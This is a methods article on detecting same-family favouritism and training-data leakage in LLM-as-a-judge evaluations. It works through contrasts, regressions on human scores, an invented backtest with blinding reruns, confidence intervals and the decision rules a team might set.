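Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 each supplied judges and answers, and no judge rated its own output. The study collected 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 family pairings × 2 orders × 4 judges). A family scored 1 for a pair it won in both orders, 0 for a pair it lost in both, and 0.5 if the winner changed with the order. A judge's support for a family is the family's average score from that judge.

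The Qwen judge's support for Qwen was 0.620. A team could compare that figure with the same judge's support for the other three families, which averaged 0.460:

0.620 − 0.460 = 0.160.

This is the within-judge contrast. Or the team could compare it with the other three judges' support for Qwen, which averaged 0.544:

0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076.

This is the between-judge contrast, which measures same-family lift. The table gives both for all four families. Because of rounding, Llama's lift differs in the last digit from the result of the subtraction.

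| Family | Support from its own judge | Own judge's support for other families | Other judges' support for this family | Within-judge contrast | Between-judge contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

The Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge looks impartial under the within-judge contrast, but their lifts are the same under the between-judge contrast. The Yi judge gave Yi average marks, while every other judge marked Yi well below average.

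A short derivation shows why the contrasts disagree. Write the support from judge j for family c as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c),

where b(c) is how far family c's average support from the whole panel lies above or below 0.5, and g(j, c) is whatever is peculiar to this judge and this family. The judges' general strictness drops out because each comparison shares out exactly one point. The b values sum to zero over the four families, and the g values sum to zero for each judge and for each family.

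For a family f and its own judge, the other three families' b values must then sum to −b(f), and that judge's other three g values must sum to −g(f, f). The within-judge contrast is

b(f) + g(f, f) − ⅓ · [−b(f) − g(f, f)] = 4/3 · [b(f) + g(f, f)].

In the between-judge contrast, b(f) appears on both sides because the family stays the same and only the judge changes:

b(f) + g(f, f) − [b(f) − ⅓ · g(f, f)] = 4/3 · g(f, f).

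The family's quality, as rated by the panel, cancels out. Qwen's average support from all four judges is 0.563, so its b is 0.063. Multiplying that by 4/3 gives 0.084, which equals the gap between 0.160 and 0.076. Yi's b is −0.060, so the same calculation subtracts 0.080 and hides Yi's lift. Answer Rank Bias, the measure from the medical rankings, also holds the answer fixed and changes the judge.

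The b values sum to zero, so both contrasts average 0.067 over the four families. A team that uses the within-judge contrast will estimate the overall lift correctly but attribute it to the wrong judges.

The overall lift of 6.7 points has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4 points, and each family's own lift is also statistically significant. But the figure slightly overstates how much a judge favours its own family. When Qwen meets Yi, one of the three other judges is Yi's own. If every judge adds L points to its own family, Yi's judge lowers the three judges' average support for Qwen by L/3, so the measured lift is 4L/3. A lift of 6.7 points therefore corresponds to an L of about 5 points, which is the lift a comparison with a true outside judge would show.

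The lift stayed positive, but its size varied. It ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points across 72 ways of analysing the data and fell to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge. In a rerun with smaller judges at full numerical precision, it was 6.6 points.

The size of the remaining favouritism is uncertain partly because of order effects. The winner changed with the order in 55.4% of pairs, and the scoring rule counts each of these as a draw, which hides any favouritism in it. Among pairs with a stable winner, the lift was 21.1 points. That isn't a better estimate, because the stable pairs come disproportionately from the Qwen judge and exclude most of the Gemma judge's pairs. A team should report the reversal rate along with the lift. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, regardless of order, its verdict reverses in 2p(1 − p) of pairs, which can't exceed 50%. A higher rate,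 such as the Gemma judge's, means the judge's verdicts depend on position.

### Could the related judge be seeing something the others miss?

The between-judge contrast removes differences in quality that the whole panel notices. It can't rule out that the Qwen judge correctly values something in Qwen's answers that the other three overlook. *Who Judges Matters* addressed this with human labels. Two annotators compared 400 pairs without knowing the source and agreed on 266 of them, and 248 of those matched pairs that all four judges had rated. (The study excluded a third annotator under criteria set in advance.)

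A regression then estimated how much an answer's odds of winning rose when it came from the judge's own model family. The coefficient was 0.370 without the human label and 0.382 with it, or about 45% higher odds in both cases. The paper takes this as evidence that answer quality doesn't explain the increase.

The check is weaker than it looks because all four judges rated every pair. Exactly one in four verdicts on any answer therefore came from a judge in its own family, whether people liked the answer or not. Relatedness and human preference are uncorrelated by design, so adding the label could hardly have lowered the coefficient. The check confirms that the between-judge contrast had already removed shared quality, but it doesn't show whether the related judge or the other three were right. To find out, one would have to count how often people sided with each on the pairs where they disagreed.

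The predictability of the text is more informative because it differs from judge to judge. The study measured it on the first 400 characters of each answer. Adding it to the regression lowered the coefficient for relatedness by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, so the related answer's advantage in odds fell from 35% to 12%.

That doesn't mean familiarity causes 61% of the favouritism, partly because coefficients from two logistic regressions aren't strictly comparable. An experiment could test for a causal effect by making answers more predictable to one judge and having human readers confirm that the answers' quality hasn't changed.

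The remaining coefficient is small but still significant (p = 0.006). Either something other than familiarity adds to the lift, or the first 400 characters measure familiarity too crudely.

A team choosing a model mainly needs to know how often the choice of judges changes the winner. With one related judge on the panel, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of the balanced panel (95% confidence interval 16.4% to 20.8%). Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. A Qwen judge alone differed from the balanced panel on 22.1% of outcomes, and a Gemma judge alone on 58.3%.

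These figures don't measure the share of outcomes that were wrong because of favouritism. The Gemma judge mostly followed the order of the answers, which is unrelated to model family. Changing the panel also changes some close results, even if none of the judges is biased.

### Regression on human scores

Human scores allow a more direct approach, which is to estimate how a judge normally responds to quality and see whether related answers score higher than that. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fitted this model:

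judge's score = constant + δ + β · (human score) + γ · (1 if the answer is the judge's own) + λ · (1 if another model in the family wrote it) + criterion effect + error.

δ allows for a lenient or strict judge, and β for how strongly the judge responds to differences that people notice. γ is self-preference, and λ is favouritism towards the rest of the family. In one of their simulated examples, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If the judge and another model both write answers that people score at 0.5, the judge gives the other model 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and itself 0.65.

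For the real data, nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, and the same nine models judged the answers on up to six criteria, such as completeness and factual correctness. Three trained people also scored each answer. The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too highly, and the GPT and Claude families also favoured other models from their own family. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family effect, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly for faithfulness to the source text.

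The effects were around 0.02, where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. That is small in absolute terms, but it matches the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could determine which of them scores higher.

The regression can rule out that a judge is merely lenient, or that it gives related answers high scores because people like them too. But noise in the human scores can make it mistake quality for favouritism. Suppose one family's answers are 0.04 better than the rest, and the human scores are so noisy that the regression finds only half of the true link between quality and the judge's score. It will then attribute 0.02 to quality and the other 0.02 to favouritism, which is about as much favouritism as the study found. This is a concern here because the raters' agreement was low after correction for chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28), although all three gave the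 same score 81% of the time.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledged the problem and repeated the analysis with a different reference score. For each family, they removed its models' answers and scores from the data and used the average score from its judges as the reference for the other families. The results were similar. Averaging several judges reduces random noise, but LLM judges may share preferences that people don't have, so the average doesn't fully replace better human labels.

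Other differences between the judge's scoring and people's can also be mistaken for favouritism. If a judge scores long answers higher than people do and its own family writes long answers, γ and λ will include that preference. Adding answer length to the regression hardly changed the estimates in this study. Formatting and tone would need the same check.

A team can subtract the estimated bias (γ or λ) from a judge's future scores, much as contextual calibration corrects verdicts. The correction applies only to answers similar to those used to estimate the bias, because in this study the bias differed between criteria, and most judges favoured their own answers more on open-ended questions than on summaries.

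### Two audits that found no family effect

Some papers that use LLM judges include a brief check for family bias and report finding none. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) had models reconstruct diagrams of cause and effect from academic papers and used DeepSeek v3.2 as the judge. To check whether the judge favoured DeepSeek R1, they compared its scores with those of Gemini 3 Flash. The gap between the two judges was 0.128 on R1's output, 0.114 on Llama 3.1 8B's and 0.122 on QwQ 32B's. They concluded there was no detectable family bias.

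This is a between-judge contrast with a single control judge, a sound but limited design. The gap on R1's output is only 0.006 to 0.014 larger than the others. The paper gives no margin of error, but the standard deviation it reports for the differences between the two judges (0.09) implies a margin of roughly ±0.016 on the 0.014 figure. A lift above about 0.03 is therefore unlikely, but the audit could easily have missed one of 0.02, the size that Spiliopoulou and colleagues found. The paper is also inconsistent about which judge a negative gap favours, so the difference might even count against R1.

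In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mark explanations of how small neural networks work. Four models, including the two judges, had written the explanations. The table shows the average scores for the two models that were also judges.

| What the judge marked | Judge | GPT-5.4's work | Gemini 3.1 Pro's work |
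|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the whole task | GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Description of the whole task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Description of one component | GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Description of one component | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Khan and colleagues found "no consistent advantage" for a judge's own family, and the scores support that wording. They don't support the stronger claim that there was no advantage. On whole tasks, each judge gave itself more than the other judge did. With two judges, the average lift is half the difference between the two gaps:

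½ · [(0.73 − 0.67) − (0.85 − 0.90)] = 0.055.

For single components, the same formula gives −0.015. The first result is close to the 6.7 points in the crossed panel, but chance could produce either result, because the benchmark has only 84 tasks and the gaps of 0.06 and 0.05 amount to about five and four of them.

Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two judges' scores for each item, so neither judge could raise a model's score alone. The comparison still isn't completely even, because GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are each scored by one unrelated judge and one that may favour them, while a model related to neither judge is scored by two unrelated judges.

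### Why the results differ

The two results that differ most, "about 90% explained" and a lift in every family, seem far apart mostly because they use different units. The excess in the replacement test averages almost 5 points outside the news summaries, and the lift in the crossed panel corresponds to a lean of about 5 points. The match is partly luck, since the first figure covers a judge's own inferior answers and the second covers its family's answers of any quality. Still, neither study gives a reason to expect that favouritism is usually zero, or that it usually accounts for most of a judge's errors.

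The type of task seems to explain some of the other differences. In both audits with null results, the judge compared each output with a reference answer, which leaves less room for its own preferences. QEDBENCH's near-zero lift for mathematical proofs fits the same pattern. The crossed panel used open-ended prompts, so the judge had only its own standards to apply. The large excess for Qwen judges on MMLU also fits, because those judges weren't given the answer key, even though one existed.

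The two studies disagree about Llama. Its judges showed a lift of 3.4 points in the crossed panel but no family effect in the regression. The studies used different Llama versions, and one collected choices between two answers while the other collected scores clustered near the top of the scale. The crossed panel also compared Llama's judge with three other LLM judges, while the regression used people as the comparison. Both results would be correct if the Llama judge's extra support went to answers that people also liked.

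### Which measure suits which backtest

If the historical labels are independent human votes, the team should use them, because they are the only yardstick here that doesn't depend on another model's taste. For pairwise verdicts, the regression becomes

log-odds that the judge picks A = constant + β · h + λ · r,

where h is 1 if people preferred A, −1 if they preferred B and 0 for a tie, and r is 1 if only A is related to the judge, −1 if only B is, and 0 otherwise. The team should assign the labels A and B at random and include comparisons between unrelated models. Suppose that, on pairs where people split evenly, the judge picks a related model 58% of the time. If it also picks one particular unrelated model 55% of the time on such pairs, much of the 8-point excess may be a general difference from human taste instead of favouritism.

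A team with human labels and several judges can test directly whether the related judge has better insight than the others. It takes the comparisons in which the related judge picked the related model and most outside judges picked the rival, and counts how often people agreed with each side. People will often agree with the majority over a single judge anyway, so the team needs the same count for disagreements in which the related judge picked the rival. If people agree with the related judge 45% of the time when it picks the rival but only 30% when it picks the related model, its extra votes for the related model are mostly mistakes.

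When a team has several judges but no usable human labels, the between-judge contrast is the best choice. All the judges should rate the same pairs in both orders. If some verdicts are missing, simple averages no longer cancel quality, and the team has to fit the model with b and g to the data instead. The team should also check how much the outside judges differ from one another. Suppose three of them give model A win rates of 48%, 50% and 55%, and the related judge gives it 57%. That is 6 points above the outside judges' average but only 2 points above the highest of their rates, a gap that could be ordinary disagreement between judges.

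Measuring the remaining favouritism takes a fair amount of data. With 194 prompts, the crossed panel measured each family's lift to within about 2.7 points. With a quarter as many prompts, that margin would double to 5.4 points, which is too wide to detect a lift like Llama's.

Sometimes a team has neither, for example because an earlier version of the judge chose the checkpoint that now serves as the label. The team can borrow questions with checkable answers and run the replacement test with an answer key in place of human votes. To test for family favouritism, it replaces a related model's wrong answer with one from an unrelated model, ideally the same wrong answer. Strong models make few mistakes on such questions, and Roytburg and colleagues had only 20 suitable MATH500 problems for Qwen2.5-72B. The result also may not apply to essays or advice, where taste matters more.

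If the backtest has only open-ended answers, one judge and no independent labels, no analysis of the verdicts can separate favouritism from quality. When a judge picks a related model 60% of the time, that model may be better, or the two models may be equal and favouritism may be adding 10 percentage points. The team then has to pay for a second judge and human votes on the comparisons where the two judges disagree.

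## A worked backtest from raw agreement to a decision

The backtest below and its results are invented. A team has records of 40 past comparisons. In each one, two models answered the same 250 prompts, human raters voted for the better answer to each prompt, and the model with more votes became the recorded winner. The team runs an LLM judge on the same answers and counts the model that the judge prefers on more prompts as the judge's pick. The judge picks the recorded winner in 34 of the 40 comparisons, or 85%.

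The textbook 95% interval, p ± 1.96·√[p(1 − p)/n], runs from 74% to 96%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated evaluations. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For small samples they recommend a Bayesian interval or Wilson's formula,

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

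where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 34 out of 40, Wilson's interval is 71% to 93%.

### Exposed and clean comparisons

The team next sorts the comparisons by exposure, before looking at which ones the judge got right. A comparison is exposed if its answers or result were public before the judge's training cutoff, and clean if neither was. Comparisons with an uncertain history count as exposed.

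| Comparisons | Judge picks the recorded winner | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 23 of 24 | 96% | 80% to 99% |
| Clean | 11 of 16 | 69% | 44% to 86% |
| All | 34 of 40 | 85% | 71% to 93% |

The textbook formula would put the upper limit for the exposed comparisons at 104%.

Fisher's exact test measures how likely such a split would be by chance. If exposure made no difference, the judge's six misses would fall at random among the 40 comparisons. There are 3,838,380 ways to choose six comparisons out of 40, and at least five of the six are clean in 112,840 of them. The p-value is 112,840/3,838,380, or about 0.03.

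The gap between the two groups is 27 points, but its size is very uncertain. Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives a range of 4 to 52 points. The clean result is also weak evidence that the judge has any skill, since random guessing would get at least 11 of 16 right about one time in ten.

### Wide and narrow margins

A p-value of 0.03 is evidence that the judge does better on the exposed comparisons, but not that leakage is the reason. Published comparisons are often between a strong model and a weak one, while a team's private records may mostly compare neighbouring checkpoints, which are harder to tell apart. Any judge would then do better on the published comparisons.

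Differences in quality alone can produce a gap this large. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi et al., 2021) backtested automatic metrics on 3,344 pairs of translation systems that Microsoft had compared using human raters. The best metric, COMET, picked the system that the raters preferred in 83.4% of all pairs and in 96.5% of the 1,717 pairs where the difference in human ratings was statistically significant, so it was right on only about 70% of the others. The invented judge's figures are almost the same, at 96% and 69%, although Kocmi et al. split the pairs by the strength of the human evidence and not by exposure.

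A judge's accuracy can depend on the gap in ability between the two models it compares, even when a question has a definite answer. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) studied judges on mathematics problems that only one of two models had solved. The judges' accuracy rose with the gap in the models' overall ability (r² above 0.78), which the paper attributes to a bias towards stronger models.

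To check for this, the team matches comparisons by human margin, which is the winner's share of the votes minus the loser's. It sets the boundary at 20 points before looking at the verdicts.

| Human margin | Exposed | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points or more | 18 of 18 | 4 of 4 |
| Under 20 points | 5 of 6 | 7 of 12 |

Three-quarters of the exposed comparisons have wide margins, compared with a quarter of the clean ones. If the exposed group had the same mix as the clean group, the judge's agreement on it would be

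(4 × 100% + 12 × 83.3%) / 16 = 87.5%.

The gap shrinks from 27 points to 19, so the difference in margins explains about 8 points. The remaining 19 points depend on just six narrow exposed comparisons. If the judge had missed one more of them, the gap would be 6 points. Fisher's test on the narrow comparisons alone gives p = 0.60, so the matched data neither show leakage nor rule it out.

The margin is only a rough measure of difficulty. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, point out that nobody has systematically studied how closely disagreement between raters follows the true gap in quality. When the margin is narrow, the label may also be wrong. If people prefer one model 53% of the time, most of 250 votes will favor the other about one time in six, and a perfect judge would then appear wrong.

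An older control judge can account for difficulty that the margin misses. Suppose it picks 20 of the 24 exposed winners and 11 of the 16 clean ones, a gap of about 15 points. That leaves 12.5 of the original 27 points as a possible effect of exposure, equivalent to three of the 24 exposed comparisons.

The margins also show which mistakes matter. Brocai and Becker use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one item beats another is

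1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)),

where Δ is the difference in their strengths. When a verdict flips, its log-likelihood changes by |Δ|, so a wrong pick is strong evidence against a judge only when the gap is wide. They tested six judges on two collections of school texts. A judge's consistency on the pairs with the widest gaps, when the order of the texts changed, correlated at 0.90 with how well it reproduced the human ranking. For the closest pairs, the correlation was 0.25 and not statistically significant.

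The invented judge made all six of its mistakes on narrow comparisons, so it may still rank a varied set of models well. But Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs matter more when the models are similar. A team choosing between neighbouring checkpoints should look mainly at the narrow clean comparisons, where the judge got 7 out of 12 right, with an interval of 32% to 81%.

### Why thousands of prompts don't replace model pairs

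The judge gave 10,000 verdicts in this backtest, one for each prompt in each comparison. Verdicts on the same two models tend to be right or wrong together, so these are not 10,000 independent tests. For example, a judge that is biased against one model's long answers may make the same mistake on many prompts.

A formula like the one for a panel's effective votes gives the number of independent verdicts that the data are worth:

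N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where N is the total number of verdicts, m is the number of prompts per comparison and ρ is the correlation between verdicts in the same comparison. If ρ is 0.1, the 10,000 verdicts are worth about 386. Doubling the prompts to 500 per comparison raises this only to 393, but doubling the number of comparisons raises it to 772. If the judge agrees with 70% of the individual votes, the margin of error is about 4.6 points instead of the 0.9 that 10,000 independent verdicts would give.

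Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found the same problem in a real evaluation, DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Standard errors that allowed for the shared passages were about three times as large as those that treated every question as independent. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions.

He also recommends the textbook interval, which Bowyer and colleagues accept for large evaluations but reject for small samples. Their warning applies here because this backtest's many verdicts come from only 40 comparisons.

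To resample by comparison, the team draws 40 comparisons at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and keeps all 250 prompts of each one it draws. It recalculates agreement, repeats the process 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For the gap between exposed and clean comparisons, it draws 24 from the exposed group and 16 from the clean group. Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling also gives intervals that are too narrow in small samples, so Wilson's formula is better for a simple count such as 11 out of 16. Resampling is more useful for measures without a simple formula, such as average agreement per prompt.

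Confidence intervals can be too narrow when a team resamples only the prompts. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) calculated 95% intervals for a metric's correlation with human scores from half of the summarisation systems and half of the documents, then checked them against the other halves. The intervals contained the new system-level correlation just 58% to 70% of the time when they resampled only the documents, and 82% to 98% of the time when they resampled both systems and documents. A follow-up, *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022), scored the same systems on many more documents. Intervals from resampling the systems narrowed by only 1% on one dataset and 6% on another.

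Forty comparisons may also involve far fewer than 80 different models. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found in *Tangled up in BLEU* that outliers often lead to falsely confident conclusions about translation metrics. A simple check is to leave out one model at a time. Suppose model K appears in six of the clean comparisons and accounts for four of the five misses. Without K, the judge is right on 9 of 10 clean comparisons, and the gap falls from 27 points to 6. The team would then have little evidence of leakage, but it would have a problem with K to investigate.

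### Reading the reruns

In the original run, the prompt showed each model's name. The team now repeats the run without the names, then again with the names still hidden and the answers rewritten. The control judge has no known relation to any model in the lineage record, so it also serves as the outside judge.

| Run | Exposed, of 24 | Clean, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Names shown | 23 | 11 |
| Blind | 18 | 11 |
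| Blind, with rewritten answers | 17 | 10 |
| Outside judge, blind | 20 | 11 |

After blinding, the judge gets five fewer exposed comparisons right and no fewer clean ones, which suggests that the names were helping it recall results or reputations. It also no longer has an advantage over the outside judge on exposed comparisons.

McNemar's test suits a rerun because it uses only the comparisons where the verdict changed. Here, five verdicts went from right to wrong and none went the other way. If each direction were equally likely, the probability of a result this one-sided would be 2 × (½)⁵, or 0.06. With so few comparisons, p falls below 0.05 only if at least six verdicts change, all in the same direction. *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluations (Chandrahas, 2026), uses this exact version of the test when fewer than 25 verdicts change.

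The 250 prompts measure how strongly the judge favoured the winner in each comparison. Suppose that, after blinding, its average support for the recorded winner falls by 6 points on exposed comparisons and by 1 point on clean ones. If the falls on exposed comparisons have a standard deviation of 8 points, the 95% interval for their average is about 3 to 9 points. This is stronger evidence than five changed winners, and the comparison is still the unit of analysis.

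The team also checks the judge's support for model R, which comes from the judge's own family. After rewriting, that support falls 5 points more than the outside judge's, which suggests that the related judge's support depends partly on R's style. The next table lists the main patterns a team may find.

| Result | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding lowers agreement on exposed comparisons only | Names bring back remembered results or reputations | Whether the human raters also saw the names |
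| Blinding lowers agreement in both groups | Names give general clues, such as a higher version number | Whether blinding removed something the task requires |
| Rewriting, but not blinding, lowers agreement on exposed comparisons only | The judge remembers the wording of published answers, or recognises a well-known model's style | Whether the judge can still identify the models |
| Rewriting lowers support for a related model, whether it won or lost | The judge prefers that model's style | Whether human raters also like the rewritten answers less |
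| Rewriting lowers agreement for both judges | The rewrite removed real differences in quality | The facts and wording of a sample |
| Both judges do equally better on exposed comparisons | Those comparisons are easier | Whether the outside judge had the same exposure |

Each additional test increases the risk of a false alarm. With four tests, Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by four, so the original 0.03 becomes 0.12. Chandrahas applies the correction to every comparison an analyst has made, including unreported ones. The team can avoid much of the problem by naming one main test in advance and treating the others as exploratory.

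### Decision rules

The team should set its standard before it runs the judge. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), for example, first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, and then compared each judge's kappa with the human level. Of 54 judges, 36 passed the first step and 27 passed both. But a judge that remembered the labels could also pass both steps, so a backtest needs a standard that applies to clean comparisons.

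Patel and colleagues set numerical thresholds for their claim that leaderboard rankings transfer poorly, and promised to publish the claim as refuted if a controlled experiment didn't meet them. Setting thresholds before running a backtest helps too, because a team that has already chosen a judge can easily find a reason to accept a disappointing result.

The invented team decides that a judge must be right on at least 70% of clean comparisons. It bases this on the cost of a wrong choice and on a second panel of raters, which picked the same winner as the first panel 80% of the time. Its rules are:

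- Accept the judge if the whole 95% interval for clean comparisons is above 70% and the judge shows no meaningful lean towards a related model.
- Restrict the judge to unrelated models if it meets the standard on those but leans towards related ones. An outside judge or human raters then decide the rest.
- Replace the judge if its whole interval is below 70%, or if an outside judge does clearly better on the same clean comparisons.
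- Collect fresh comparisons if the interval includes 70%.

The judge's interval on clean comparisons is 44% to 86%, so the last rule applies. Its score of 23 out of 24 on exposed comparisons doesn't change that. The outside judge also got 11 of the 16 clean comparisons right, so there is no reason yet to switch. Until the new results arrive, the team uses the judge only with names removed and has people check any choice that matters.

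Correcting the judge's scores may seem like a cheaper solution. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to do this for judges that mark answers right or wrong. It estimates the judge's error rates from a set of human labels and adjusts the score as follows:

corrected score = (share of answers the judge passes + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

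Sensitivity is the share of correct answers the judge passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it fails. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

The correction can make the comparison worse if the judge's error rates differ between models, as they do when leakage affects the judge. Suppose model A is right on 60% of questions and model B on 55%. For A, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7, so it passes 60% of the answers. For B, the figures are 0.9 and 0.6, so it passes 67.5%. If the team applies A's error rates to both models, the corrected scores are 60% for A and 75% for B. The correction doubles B's lead from 7.5 points to 15, although A is 5 points better.

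Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same kind of reversal on real biology questions. Using shared error rates for two models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model, and warns that similar values don't guarantee that a shared correction is safe. In the example above, J is 0.5 for both models.

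### Fresh comparisons with sealed labels

Fresh comparisons use new prompts and models released after the judge's training cutoff. The team first fixes the judge's version, prompt, settings and rule for ties. Human raters then vote without seeing the models' names or the judge's verdicts, and someone outside the team keeps the votes sealed. The team opens them only after storing the judge's verdicts in a file that nobody can change.

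*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) followed this order, publishing rankings from automatic metrics and LLM judges before the human assessments that would replace them. It also warns that developers may have used such judges to optimise the competing systems. Sealing the labels doesn't prevent this, so the team also needs to check whether the judge helped train or select any of the new models.

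If the judge is really right 85% of the time, about 70 comparisons give an 80% chance of showing that it meets the 70% standard. If it is right 80% of the time, the same chance takes about 160 comparisons. The team collects 70 comparisons between unrelated models and another 20 between R and an unrelated model.

| Fresh comparisons | Judge picks the human winner | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
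| Unrelated models | 60 of 70 | 86% | 76% to 92% |
| R against an unrelated model | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| All | 74 of 90 | 82% | 73% to 89% |

The judge meets the standard overall but is biased towards R. Human raters preferred R in ten of its 20 comparisons. The judge agreed with them on all ten of those, but on only four of the ten that R lost. Fisher's test gives p = 0.01 for that difference, and the team confirms that R's losses weren't closer than its wins. Under its rules, the team keeps the judge for unrelated models, always with the names removed, and sends comparisons involving R to human raters.

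The team can use this fresh set as a sealed test only once. If it changes the judge's prompt after seeing the labels, the next version needs new comparisons. If it publishes the results, they may end up in a later judge's training data.

### What a backtest report should disclose

- The judge's exact version, prompt, settings and training cutoff, along with the lineage record for the judge and all compared models.
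- The number of comparisons, different models and prompts, each as a separate figure.
- Who made the historical labels and when, how often the raters agreed, and whether they saw model names or a judge's verdict.
- The rule for sorting comparisons into exposed, clean and uncertain, and whether the team fixed it before seeing the verdicts.
- Agreement and a 95% interval for exposed and clean comparisons, with separate results for wide and narrow human margins.
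- The treatment of ties and of verdicts that change with the order of the answers.
- The judge's errors for and against each compared model, with related models shown separately.
- The method behind each interval, including whether the team resampled prompts, comparisons or models.
- The score of a simple rule, such as always picking the newer model or the longer answer.
- The number of verdicts that changed in each direction when the team hid names or rewrote answers, and the outside judge's results on the same comparisons.
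- Every test the team ran, any correction for multiple tests, and every comparison it excluded, with the reason.
- The standard the team set in advance, the decision it reached, and whether the labels stayed sealed until the judge had run.
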